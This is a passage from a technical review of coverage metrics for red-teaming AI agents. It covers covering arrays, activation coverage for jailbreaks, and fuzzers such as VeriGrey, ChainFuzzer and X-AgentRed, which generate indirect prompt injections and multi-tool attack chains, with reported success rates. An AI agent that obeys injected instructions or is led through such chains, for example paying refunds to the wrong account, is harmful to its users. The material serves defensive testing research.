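The number of features in a history might matter more than which ones they are. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that failures on most pairs of instructions were barely correlated, even though models had trouble following many instructions together. The six-test array would be poor at finding such a failure because no test has more than six of the ten features. Adding one history with all ten would be an easy precaution.

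A failure in a covering array also needs follow-up, since each test sets ten features and any of them might be responsible. *VLTest* (2026), which looks for failures in models that read images and text, uses four runs: the original input, each of two changes alone, and both together. This check rejected 22.5% of the apparent joint failures. Most of the rejections came from rechecking the joint input, not from finding that one change was enough to cause the failure. An agent's replies vary, so each of the four cases would need repeated runs.

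No one appears to have tried covering arrays for agent histories. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) comes fairly close by enumerating situations in which an agent's tool calls could cause harm and auditing how many of them a test set covers, but it assumes that users have no malicious intent. Bhardwaj's proposed overall score combines separate coverage measures, so a suite can reach full coverage of both tools and underlying models while testing each tool with only one model.

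### Covering the order of events

A yes-or-no feature records that something happened but not when. Kuhn and colleagues warn that combinatorial testing may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. An agent is software of this kind.

A sequence covering array addresses this with a set of tests that includes every order of any t events, with other events allowed in between. For t = 2, any list of the events and its reverse are enough. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders, but the arrays in NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* cover every order of any three of them with 14 tests and of any four with 72. Allowing gaps makes sense because the failures in the reports NIST reviewed generally depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another. A planted document that takes effect several steps later fits this pattern.

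Each event occurs once per test, but exposing the payout fault takes two refund requests, one before the approval and one after the account change. If the tester treats these requests as separate events, the refund agent has seven events. Five must occur in the right order, and a failed identity check must not interrupt them. Only one in 180 orderings meets these conditions, so 12 tests that cover every order of three events could easily miss the fault.

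Starting from a saved state with an approved refund makes the search much easier. The test then needs an account change followed by a refund request, with no failed identity check before the request. One in six orderings of the inputs meets these conditions. Combining history features with short sequences may therefore work better than covering long sequences from the start of a conversation.

If the system keeps its state between tests, the order of the tests also matters. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023) describes a file system that fails if a program fills a file and then tries to write at the end of it. Six tests that together cover every pair of settings don't trigger the failure in their original order, but they do when the third and fourth tests are swapped.

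Their main theorem applies when one combination has to come before another. Running s covering arrays in a row is necessary and sufficient to include every series of s combinations of t values. Suppose an agent with persistent memory receives tasks that differ in ten yes-or-no ways, such as whether they include a document. Running the six-test array twice gives 12 tasks, which cover all 32,400 cases of one pair of values followed by another. The theorem doesn't ensure that the first task's effect lasts until the second, because a task in between may undo it.

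### Setting and checking the features

To use these arrays on a multi-step run, a red team needs enough control of the harness to trigger compaction, load memory from another session, cause a tool error and restore saved states. An outside tester with only a chat window can share a document or fail an identity check, but may be unable to do these other things. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a company that builds an agent on a rented model can still use it.

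The team also has to decide when a feature counts as present. If the agent reads the document only after the attack has failed, the test hasn't covered an attack with a document in the context. A sensible witness rule would check the trace for every feature at the moment of the attack. Some features need a more precise definition, since "context compacted", for instance, might mean that the harness ran a summary or that the summary dropped a rule.

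### Neuron coverage and recurrent networks

The features in a covering array come from the tester, who may choose badly. Coverage of activations uses the model's own computations instead. Its simplest form is neuron coverage, which the DeepXplore system introduced in 2017:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : a(n, x) > θ for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

A neuron n in the set N counts as covered if at least one test input x in the suite T pushes its activation a(n, x) above the threshold θ. Counting covered neurons resembles counting the lines of a program that tests have run, but running a line has a definite meaning in the program, whereas a threshold of θ = 0.25 is arbitrary.

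In 2019, Xiaoning Du and colleagues designed DeepStellar for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a fixed-size vector, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The method has four steps:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the hidden state after each item.
2. Use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, to reduce each one to a few numbers.
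3. Divide the range of each number into equal intervals. This produces a grid, and each cell is an abstract state.
4. Count the moves between cells to build a Markov chain.

State coverage is the share of cells visited during training that the tests also visit, and transition coverage is the equivalent share for moves between cells. Another criterion counts visits to regions that training never reached. DeepStellar is close to what an agent tester wants because it measures state coverage without requiring anyone to define the states by hand.

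Dividing the state vector into a grid doesn't transfer directly to current language models. A transformer can draw on stored values for every earlier token, so its internal state grows with the context and no single vector summarises it. The grid is also practical only in a few dimensions. Three dimensions with ten intervals each give 1,000 cells, but 64 dimensions with two intervals each give about 1.8 × 10^19.

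Researchers soon questioned whether such coverage finds failures. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Zenan Li and colleagues found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs it contained. They suggested that earlier successes came more from the search for adversarial inputs than from coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to raise neuron coverage and found that the resulting suites detected fewer defects and that their inputs were less natural.

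*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and still listed the relationship between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

### Jailbreaks and neuron coverage

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) may have made the first thorough attempt to apply these criteria to language models, in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. They studied jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Only five of the existing criteria were practical at this scale. Several others needed activations from all the training data, and storing them for just 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes.

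In one experiment, Llama-2-7b-chat received 200 queries of each of four kinds: ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests, and the same harmful requests with an attack added. In an early layer, harmful requests with and without the attack formed one cluster, but by the last layer they had separated. A detector based on coverage distinguished normal queries from jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 93.61%, starting from the first token of the reply.

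This shows that activations contain information about attacks, but not that high coverage makes a good test suite. The clustering experiment used attacks made by adding strings of often meaningless text, so some of the separation might reflect the strange wording. An instruction hidden in a well-written invoice may be harder to distinguish.

### Coverage along safety-related directions

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to measure only the activations that matter for safety. They feed 100 harmful prompts, the calibration set, to a model and record activations in four middle layers. PCA then finds 64 directions in each layer. The score of a test prompt x on direction j is:

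f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the prompt's activation vector, μ is the average for the calibration set and v_j is the direction. RACC combines these scores into six criteria. Three treat directions separately, measuring how many the suite activates strongly, how many rank among the two strongest for some prompt, and how many levels of intensity the suite reaches. The other three concern combinations, measuring how many of 32 clusters the suite visits, how many pairs of directions it activates together, and how many clusters have a prompt far from their centre.

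A useful criterion should rise when a tester adds new attacks and stay almost flat when the tester adds padding. The researchers checked this on three open-weight models with about seven billion parameters each, using two collections of harmful prompts. The table gives the average change in coverage after adding different kinds of prompt to a basic suite:

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
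|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +11.0% | +8.8% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +6.7% | +7.8% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +2.7% | +21.6% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +17.9% | +9.6% | +12.9% |

The neuron criteria rose most for harmless prompts, so a tester could have raised the score by adding small talk. Basic neuron coverage, by contrast, was already at least 99% for the basic suite, so it had almost no room to rise.

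RACC was also better at choosing tests. Each method was used to select half of the batches from pools where half the prompts were paraphrases or harmless. On SorryBench, 75% of the prompts chosen by RACC's individual criteria were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria. Random selection would have given about 50%, so neuron coverage did worse than random selection here.

The evidence that RACC favours successful jailbreaks is weaker. When Wei and colleagues varied the settings on Vicuna, one of the three models, extra harmful prompts raised coverage more than successful jailbreaks did in 29 of 36 cases. They nevertheless write that jailbreaks consistently raised the three individual criteria more. The same tables give much stronger support for RACC's resistance to harmless padding.

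The pair criterion is also looser than pairwise coverage in a covering array, because it requires two directions to be active together but doesn't require either one to appear without the other. One harmless-sounding question about how a model protects user data from hackers activated 24 directions and so covered 276 of the 2,016 pairs (14%). On the Qwen model, the basic suites covered nearly every pair, so the criterion could hardly distinguish one suite from another.

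### Activations during an agent run

RACC measures single prompts, so using it on an agent would require several changes. The first is to record activations at every decision, for example just before each tool call, so that they reflect the whole history. RACC deliberately gives little credit to harmless prompts. That is sensible for separate requests, but scoring each message in an agent's history separately would hide the effect Sun and colleagues found from ordinary earlier tasks. Measuring activations at the harmful request, after those tasks, could at least capture that effect.

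The calibration set would also have to change. The directions that Wei and colleagues examined correspond to topics such as harassment, weapons and self-harm, which have little to do with paying a refund to the wrong account. For the refund agent, the set could contain moments just before proper and improper payments. Even then, a suite of entirely new attacks might get a low score because the calibration set was too narrow. Test suites whose harm categories were absent from the calibration set scored 25% lower on average than suites with matching categories.

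A tester could borrow from DeepStellar to cover changes of state as well as states, by counting moves between clusters from one tool call to the next. With 32 clusters there are 1,024 possible moves, including staying in the same cluster. The tester wouldn't know how many of these the agent can make, so the percentage would have an uncertain denominator, as it does in other coverage measures. Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle, since 64 scores in each of four layers take about a kilobyte per decision.

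Access to activations is a harder problem. The model's developer and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them. A company that uses a closed model through an API normally can't, and an outside evaluator needs the developer's help. Results from an open-weight substitute would describe a different model. Even with access, a model update can change the directions, so testers would have to recalibrate and couldn't simply compare the new coverage figure with the old one.

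Wei and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters and left frontier models and closed APIs to future work. A developer could return only the cluster number for each decision, which would let customers count clusters without seeing the activations. Attackers might also use those counts as feedback to refine jailbreak prompts, as Zhou and colleagues did with coverage.

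## Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Coverage can guide a search for failures, or it can score a finished suite. It works as a guide if a search finds more failures when it favours inputs that make the agent do something new. It works as a score if a suite with 90% coverage tends to find more failures than one with 60%. A measure can be a good guide but a poor score. In the refund agent, a search that favours new states will reach the approved state, where the payout fault is. But the 32-step tour misses about a third of the single transfer faults that the smallest W-method suite catches, even though both have 100% transition coverage.

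### Coverage and suite size in ordinary software

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) is the best-known evidence against using coverage to score test suites. Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 suites by drawing at random from the existing tests of five large Java programs, then measured each suite's coverage and counted how many small planted faults it caught. Coverage had a moderate to high correlation with fault detection when they ignored suite size, but usually only a low to moderate one among suites of the same size. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple ones. They still recommend coverage for finding under-tested parts of a program, but not as a quality target.

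*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a short review from It Will Never Work in Theory with the same title as the paper, takes this to mean that the number of tests has most of the predictive value. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite* (2015), a reply from a researcher who works on planted faults, points out that the paper's main result was a strong relation between coverage and fault detection, which became weak only among suites of equal size.

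Much of the later debate is about whether experiments should hold suite size fixed. Suppose random suites of ten tests cover 40% to 45% of a program and random suites of 100 tests cover 80% to 83%. Suites of the same size barely differ in coverage, so comparing them has little chance of showing whether coverage predicts fault detection. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) argue that size is neither a confounding factor nor something experimenters should set directly. A tester who pursues coverage keeps adding tests until nothing is left to cover, and this determines the size of the suite. If a criterion finds more faults because it requires more tests, holding size fixed removes part of its benefit.

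That objection is fair for tests that cost almost nothing to run. But red teams pay for every agent run, so they often have a fixed budget and want to know how to spend it. The comparison at equal size is the useful one for them.

According to *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), developers usually want to know whether the one test suite they have is good enough, and seldom choose between several suites for the same program. Across a large set of open-source projects, statement coverage predicted the detection of planted faults better than block, branch or path coverage did. So coverage can help tell a well-tested project from a poorly tested one, even if it can't rank two similar suites for the same project.

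### State feedback for servers and JavaScript engines

The case for using coverage to guide testing comes mostly from fuzzers, which usually favour inputs that run new code. In 2020, Van-Thuan Pham, Marcel Böhme and Abhik Roychoudhury released AFLNet, a fuzzer for network servers that also tracks the server's state. It mutates recorded message sequences and infers the state from the status codes in the server's replies, so it can focus on states it has rarely reached.

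Status codes have the same weakness as the refund agent's replies, since a server can send the same code from two different states. In 2022, Jinsheng Ba and colleagues built a fuzzer that reads the state from inside the program. They examined 50 widely used protocol implementations, and every one stored its state in variables with named values, such as INIT or READY. The fuzzer records the sequence of these values. It found state-dependent bugs about twice as fast as the fuzzer it extended, and exercised roughly ten times as many state sequences.

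JavaScript engines, which run the code in web pages, are much larger and have no single variable for the state. *State-Aware Fuzzing of JavaScript Engines with LLM-Guided Instrumentation* (Wong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to select what to record. The model reads the source code, developers' comments, old bug reports and internal checks, then inserts small probes that record combinations of values, such as an object's type and the region of memory it occupies. The resulting fuzzer, StateLens, keeps any input that produces a new combination, even if the input runs no new code.

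StateLens uses the same mutation engine and corpus strategy as an existing fuzzer, Fuzzilli, and differs only in its feedback. Over 72 hours on six JavaScript engines, StateLens found 39 bugs and Fuzzilli found 23. Their edge coverage, the share of jumps between blocks of code that the tests took, was nearly the same. On V8, the engine in Chrome, StateLens reached 15.85% and Fuzzilli 15.30%. This is good evidence that state feedback helps a search find bugs.

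Removing probes at random made StateLens worse, again with almost no effect on edge coverage:

| Probes kept | Bugs in V8 | Bugs in QuickJS | Edge coverage in V8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 5 | 15.85% |
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 15.83% |
| 30% | 10 | 2 | 15.78% |
| 10% | 9 | 2 | 15.74% |

The choice of probes matters as well as their number. When Wong and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with GLM 4.7, it inserted more probes in both engines, but StateLens found 12 bugs in V8 and four in QuickJS. The weaker models they tried tended to record coarser facts, such as whether the engine had entered a function.

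The same experiment gives much less support for using state coverage as a score. The fuzzer HLPFuzz covered more of the recorded states than Fuzzilli on all six engines, by 18% on average, but Fuzzilli found more bugs, second only to StateLens. StateLens had 72% more state coverage than Fuzzilli, which is unsurprising because its own probes define the states and its search favours inputs that reach new ones.

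An agent tester could copy part of this method, because a harness is ordinary code. Probes in it could record whether an approval exists, whether the context has been compacted and which tool the agent is calling. But V8's developers left more than 33,000 internal checks that hint at which conditions matter, and nobody has written an equivalent for the inside of a language model.

### Rewarding new sequences of tool calls

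VeriGrey, the agent-testing system by Zhang and colleagues, brings this approach to agents. Böhme and Roychoudhury worked on it too. The system tests for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads during a task. Its signal is the sequence of tools the agent calls, and it works like this:

1. It runs each starting attack once and records the tool calls.
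2. It picks an earlier attack and decides how many variants of it to try. The attack earns one variant for leading to a new tool, one for a new transition from one tool to the next, and one for a new sequence as a whole.
3. A language model writes the variants, and VeriGrey runs the agent on each.
4. If a variant succeeds, VeriGrey saves it as a vulnerability. If it fails but produces a new sequence, VeriGrey keeps it as a starting point for more variants.

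A new tool almost always adds a new transition and a new sequence, so in practice an attack that reaches a new tool gets three variants. An attack that only connects known tools in a new way gets two, and one that only rearranges known transitions gets one.

The main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated workplace, travel, banking and messaging tools. Each of its 97 user tasks became a separate campaign of up to 100 agent runs, with an average of 8.7 injected tasks for the attacker to get done. GPT-4.1 powered both the agent and the attack writer. Zhang and colleagues also tried VeriGrey without the feedback, and without its other main component, which is a particular way of writing attacks. The table gives the share of injected tasks that the agent carried out at least once:

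| Version | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with neither component | 37.7% | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% |
| Feedback only | 44.0% | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% |
| Attack-writing method only | 59.6% | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Both (full VeriGrey) | 70.7% | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% |

The full system beats the baseline by 33 percentage points, but feedback explains only part of the gain. Removing feedback lowers performance by 11.1 points, while removing the attack-writing method lowers it by 26.7.

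On the hard tasks, which tend to need more steps or more sensitive actions, feedback adds 21.7 points when the attacks are good and about two points when they are not. The comparison is rough because the baseline may differ from the feedback-only version in other ways. The result makes sense if feedback works by preserving partial progress. An attack that gets the agent halfway produces a new sequence of tool calls that the search can build on, whereas one that the agent ignores produces only the usual calls.

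One case from a trial on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, fits this explanation. The agent tried twice to carry out an injected task, using a different shell command each time, and failed both times before a later variant succeeded. Across ten injected tasks, VeriGrey completed nine and the baseline completed six.

The 11.1 points warrant some caution. The full system shows the attack writer the tool calls from the failed attempt, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the version without feedback hides them. If it does, some of the benefit may come from the extra information rather than from coverage. Zhang and colleagues also report no repeat runs. They describe the signal as including each tool's arguments as well as its name. If the system compares both, two emails with slightly different wording count as different behaviour, and nearly every run looks new.

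The experiment provides almost no evidence about coverage as a score. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tools, transitions or sequences each campaign covered, so readers can't check whether the campaigns with higher coverage completed more injected tasks.

A search can also use signals other than novelty. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, reward an attack for how far it moves the agent along a known harmful sequence of tool calls. On AgentDojo, their system succeeded in 41.8% of attacks on a small Qwen model, compared with 34.9% for the best automatic alternative. A simpler version that ignored the size of differences in progress moved agents further along the harmful sequence than training on success and failure alone, but it completed fewer attacks. A search can therefore get better at producing its signal without finding more failures, and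 the same could happen with coverage. Rewarding progress also requires someone to write down the harmful sequence first, so it can't lead a search to a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

### The same chains with different attacks

A harmful outcome often requires several tools. An agent might download a file with one tool, save it with another and run it with a third. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) aims to cover such chains. Its program reads the source code of an agent's tools to find those that can do something dangerous, such as run a command, with input that an outsider might influence. It then works backwards to find which other tools could supply that input.

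In 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools, this produced 2,388 chains. For 2,213 of them (93%), ChainFuzzer found a request that led the agent through the whole chain in five consecutive runs. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 (82.74%) needed more than one tool, so a suite that covered every tool separately could have missed most of the vulnerabilities.

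Wu and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Full system | 365 |
| One fixed attack text, with no variations | 132 |
| No repair of requests that fail to follow the chain | 96 |
| No search for chains | 63 |

The bottom row shows that listing chains gave the search useful targets, although the result partly follows from the setup, since a system that never looks for chains will find only single-tool vulnerabilities, and there were exactly 63 of those. A comparison with randomly chosen chains on the same budget would better test whether ChainFuzzer picks the right ones.

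Two versions of ChainFuzzer can have the same 93% chain coverage, even though one finds 132 vulnerabilities with a fixed attack text and the other finds 365 by varying it. Their coverage can be the same because ChainFuzzer varies the attack only after it has found a request that follows the chain. A report that gave only the coverage would make the two versions look equally thorough.

Varying an attack finds more failures than repeating it. On 100 known vulnerabilities, five repeats of one attack text succeeded in 18.2% of runs, while five different versions succeeded in 88.6%. The full system had already confirmed all 100 vulnerabilities, which favours the varied attacks, but the gap is very large. With 59 runs per obligation, trying many different attacks is probably better than repeating one 59 times.

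### Tool coverage and harm

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing coverage and failures in agents. Its system builds a graph in which an edge joins two tools if the effect of one can make the other usable. It samples paths that end in a potentially harmful tool and turns each path into a harmless-looking user request, with circumstances that could make the outcome harmful. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send a summary of a billing dispute to a team channel, and the agent posts the customer's details to a channel shared with an outside company.

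Jung and colleagues compared X-AgentRed with two earlier methods, STAC and TRACE. Each produced 250 scenarios for each of four agents, in a simulated environment with 914 tools. A scenario counted as harmful only if two model judges agreed. These are the averages across the four agents:

| Method | Tools used at least once | Harmful scenarios | Tool calls per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 23.7% | 2.7% | 3.3 |
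| STAC | 13.9% | 10.5% | 7.8 |
| X-AgentRed | 41.5% | 19.2% | 23.2 |

X-AgentRed comes first on both coverage and harm, but TRACE comes second on coverage and last on harm, so coverage is not a reliable score. For all four agents, TRACE has higher coverage than STAC but scores lower on harm. The scoring rule may partly explain this, because it requires every user request to be benign, whereas TRACE starts from harmful tasks and splits them up. TRACE's coverage also includes tools it used while searching for attacks. A coverage percentage does not show these differences between methods.

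Suite size complicates this comparison too. The three methods had equal numbers of scenarios but very unequal numbers of tool calls. X-AgentRed made about 5,800 calls per agent and reached about 379 tools, while STAC made about 1,950 calls and reached about 127. Both made roughly 15 calls for each tool they reached. New tools usually get harder to find as a search goes on, so sustaining that rate over more calls is a point in X-AgentRed's favour, but a much longer STAC run might have closed some of the gap. Jung and colleagues didn't equalise effort and ran each configuration once.

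How much harm a suite finds also depends on the agent, so coverage alone can't predict it. X-AgentRed covered 37.1% of the tools with Claude Opus 4.8 and 37.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it found harm in 7.6% of scenarios with Claude and 18.0% with DeepSeek. A suite that finds little harm may be weak, or it may be a good test of a safe agent.

When X-AgentRed finds a harmful path, it makes new paths by swapping tools that weren't essential to the harm. These variations were harmful 27.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for paths sampled at random. They raise both tool coverage and the number of harmful scenarios, but many could be the same weakness in a different setting. The 192 harmful scenarios had 190 different planned paths, but Jung and colleagues note that such differences in structure don't establish distinct causes.

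### Coverage of written requirements

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* gives better support for coverage as a score. It studies code that a language model writes from a description, and its criterion counts how many of the description's requirements the tests check. In one example, a function must average the whole numbers from n to m, round the result and convert it to binary, but return −1 if n is greater than m. If the generated code omits the last requirement, two ordinary tests can run every line of it. Only a third test, with n greater than m, exposes the fault, but that test is redundant under statement coverage because it runs no new lines.

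To decide whether a test T covers a requirement Rᵢ, the method uses a second language model and this rule:

H(T | R with extra attention to Rᵢ) − H(T | R) < τ

Here R is the full set of requirements, H measures how improbable the test is under the model, and τ is a threshold at or slightly below zero. If making the model attend more to Rᵢ lowers H, the test probably concerns Rᵢ. In practice, the researchers ask the model whether the test follows from the requirements and use the probability of a single answer token.

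The study accounted for suite size. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, going from no coverage to full coverage in a suite of three tests raised the chance of detecting a fault by 39 percentage points when Qwen2.5-Coder measured the coverage and by 15 points when Gemma 3 did. On harder problems from LiveCodeBench, the gains were seven and nine points, respectively. In larger suites, the benefit shrank or disappeared. So this kind of coverage helps predict whether a suite will detect a fault, even after accounting for its size, but mostly when the suite is small.

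The researchers also used coverage as a guide. They gave a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, either the faulty code with its untested lines marked or the description with its untested requirements marked, and asked for more tests:

| Problems | Guidance | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (88 faults) | Untested lines | 54 | 16 |
| HumanEval+ (88 faults) | Untested requirements | 81 | 43 |
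| LiveCodeBench (68 faults) | Untested lines | 35 | 16 |
| LiveCodeBench (68 faults) | Untested requirements | 52 | 39 |

A test triggers a fault if the faulty and correct programs behave differently on it. It detects the fault only if its expected answer is also correct. When untested lines were marked, most of the tests that triggered a fault had the wrong expected answer, perhaps because the model derived that answer from the faulty code. Much of the advantage of requirement coverage may therefore come from more accurate expected answers. The experiment did not include a condition with the description but no marks, so it can't separate the value of the two.

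Agent developers could apply the idea to the instructions they give their agents. For the refund agent, one requirement would be "Cancel an approved refund if the payout account changes." But a test that changes the account before any approval uses much the same words, so the model might count the requirement as covered. A tester would also need to check the agent's state in the trace. The method requires access to the measuring model's attention, so closed models can't be used to measure coverage.

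### An experiment to test coverage as a score

None of these agent studies compares suites of equal size and different coverage on failures that somebody else found. An experiment of that kind could work as follows:

1. Freeze one agent, including its model version, harness and tools.
2. Collect a large pool of attacks from several teams. Run each one a few times, with logs that record tool calls, declared states and, where possible, activations.
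3. Build many suites from the pool with the same number of runs, about the same number of tool calls and the same mix of attack techniques. Some should have high coverage and some low.
4. Give independent attackers, who have seen neither the pool nor the coverage criteria, a fixed amount of time to attack the same agent. Group the failures they find by cause.
5. Score each suite by the share of those causes that it had already exposed.

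Researchers could use the same logs to measure coverage of declared workflows, tool sequences and activations, and compare how well each predicts later failures. They should also compare these criteria with measures that are easier to compute, such as how varied the attack texts are. If coverage predicts later failures no better than these measures do, a team could skip measuring it.

Steps 2 and 3 are affordable because a tester can draw thousands of suites from one set of runs, much as Inozemtseva and Holmes did with existing Java tests. Running 5,000 attacks five times each takes 25,000 runs. That would cost about $750 at three cents per run, the price in Bhardwaj's AgentAssay experiments, though long attacks on a larger model would cost far more.

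The independent attackers account for most of the experiment's cost. Suppose a high-coverage suite has exposed 45% of the failure causes they find and a low-coverage suite has exposed 30%. The experiment would need about 160 distinct causes to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, assuming the causes are independent. Comparing many suites averages out chance differences in how the experimenters built them, but not chance variation in which failures the attackers found.

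The attackers' methods also have to be independent of those used by the teams that built the pool. If both groups use the same language model to write attacks, they may overlook the same weaknesses. High-coverage suites could then look excellent because nobody searched for the weaknesses they miss.

The objection from Chen and colleagues would still apply, since testers don't build real suites by sampling from a pool. A second trial could address it by giving red teams equal budgets and showing only half of them a running coverage report. If the teams with the report expose more of the failures that the independent attackers later find, coverage is useful for guiding testers, whether or not it is a good measure of a suite's quality.

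A first experiment with planted faults would be easier. Experimenters could delete the line of harness code that clears an approval, or remove one rule from the agent's instructions, and see which test suites detect the fault. They would know exactly how many faults they had planted. But planted faults might favour the criterion that counts the same kind of item. Deleted instructions would favour requirement coverage, for example, and missing state changes would favour transition coverage. The planted faults might also leave out attacks that work only because of how the model processes one particular invoice.

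## Estimating what a test suite has not yet seen

A tester who can't list everything an agent might do can still estimate how much of it the tests have missed. Ecologists make similar estimates when they survey a forest without a list of its species, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software. It treats each test run as a captured animal and the program's behavior in that run as the animal's species. The tester decides what counts as a species, such as a path through the code or a kind of crash. For an agent, one natural choice is the sequence of tools it calls.

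The ecologists' methods estimate how often something new will turn up, but not what it will be. They don't assume that similar inputs behave alike, so they avoid one objection to extrapolating from software tests. Some computer scientists have doubted that such extrapolation can work. John Rushby, for example, argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas software can handle one input correctly and fail on a very similar one. Böhme (2018) discusses his objection in *Assurance in Software Testing*.

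### The chance of something new

Suppose a red team runs 500 attacks on an agent and sees 40 distinct tool sequences, 15 of which occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new sequence is:

U = f₁/n = 15/500 = 3%

Here f₁ is the number of singletons (sequences seen exactly once), and n is the number of runs. I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

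The estimate works because, if the runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, any of the 500 could equally well have come last. A run placed last would have produced a new sequence only if none of the other 499 runs contained it, which is true of exactly 15 runs. The chance of a new sequence on the last run was therefore about 15 in 500, or 3%. This is the chance after 499 runs rather than 500, so the estimate is very slightly too high on average. It is also noisy, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 5%.

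The Chao1 estimate uses the same data to work out how many sequences there are in total. If d is the number of distinct sequences seen and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice, the total is about:

S = d + f₁²/(2f₂)

If five sequences occurred twice, the estimate is 40 + 225/10, or about 62 sequences, so the red team has seen about 64% of them. The unseen sequences together account for about 3% of runs, so each occurs about once in 750 runs on average.

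The formula is accurate when the rare sequences are all about equally rare. In that case, the ratio of unseen sequences to those seen once is half the ratio of those seen once to those seen twice. If some are much rarer than others, more sequences remain unseen than the formula estimates, so it is safer to treat 62 as a minimum and 64% as a maximum. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier evaluations on software found the same tendency to underestimate.

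These counts can also help a team decide how many more tests to run. By the formulas in Böhme's roadmap, another 500 runs would reveal about 11 new sequences and reduce the chance that the next run reveals a new one to 1.5%. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would take about 2,550 more runs.

### A coverage score that can fall

In AgentAssay, Bhardwaj defines path coverage as the number of distinct paths observed divided by the Chao1 estimate of the total. Unlike most coverage scores, this one can fall when a team adds a test. In the example, the score after one more run depends on what that run shows:

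| What run 501 shows | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total | Path coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common sequence | 15 | 5 | 62.5 | 64% |
| A new sequence | 16 | 5 | 66.6 | 62% |
| A sequence seen once before | 14 | 6 | 56.3 | 71% |
| A sequence seen twice before | 15 | 4 | 68.1 | 59% |

Bhardwaj acknowledges that a new path can temporarily lower the score, which is reasonable because finding something new suggests that there is more to find. But the bottom row shows that the score can also fall when a run finds nothing new. Either kind of fall breaks Weyuker's monotonicity axiom. If a team required 63% coverage before release, a suite that met the requirement could fail it after one more run.

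### From new behaviour to undiscovered failures

To connect new behaviour with failures, Böhme treats a failing run as a separate species from a correct run with the same behaviour. If no run has failed yet, the first failure will be a new species, so the chance of a failure on the next run can't be higher than the chance of a new species. In the example, the estimated limit is 3%, and it covers only failures that the oracle can recognise.

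This bound holds on average over many test campaigns, but it may not hold in the campaigns that find no failures. Suppose an agent pays the wrong account in 0.1% of runs, always through its most common tool sequence. A campaign of 500 runs has a 61% chance of missing the fault. If it does, the fault adds nothing to the count of singletons, and the estimate is zero if every other sequence has appeared several times.

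When a team has found no failures, counting clean runs gives better evidence than Good–Turing. If the oracle catches every failure, 500 clean runs rule out a failure rate above 0.6% with 95% confidence. Good–Turing is more useful after the team has found some failures and wants to know how often a different kind will appear.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) treats each report from a trial version as a draw from the user population and each distinct defect as a species. If s defects appear exactly once in n reports, s/n is an upper estimate of the share of users who will encounter a defect that testing missed.

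Their model divides defects into ordinary ones, which recur, and a reservoir of defects so rare that no two users ever report the same one. The explanation that makes the data most likely puts every singleton in the reservoir, which then has a share of s/n. Some singletons are really ordinary defects that happened to appear once, so the estimate is too high on average. It doesn't require the developer to know how many defects there are or how people use the software, but it does need three things:

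- The reports are independent draws from the people who will use the released software.
- The data record every encounter with a defect. A bug tracker that keeps one entry per defect would make every defect look like a singleton.
- The software stays the same.

The paper tests the estimate only on simulated data. With 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, compared with a true figure of 27.7%. But it was at or above the true figure in only 53% of samples, and in 89% when there were 100 reports. A team that wants to be confident in the limit would therefore need to add a margin for sampling error.

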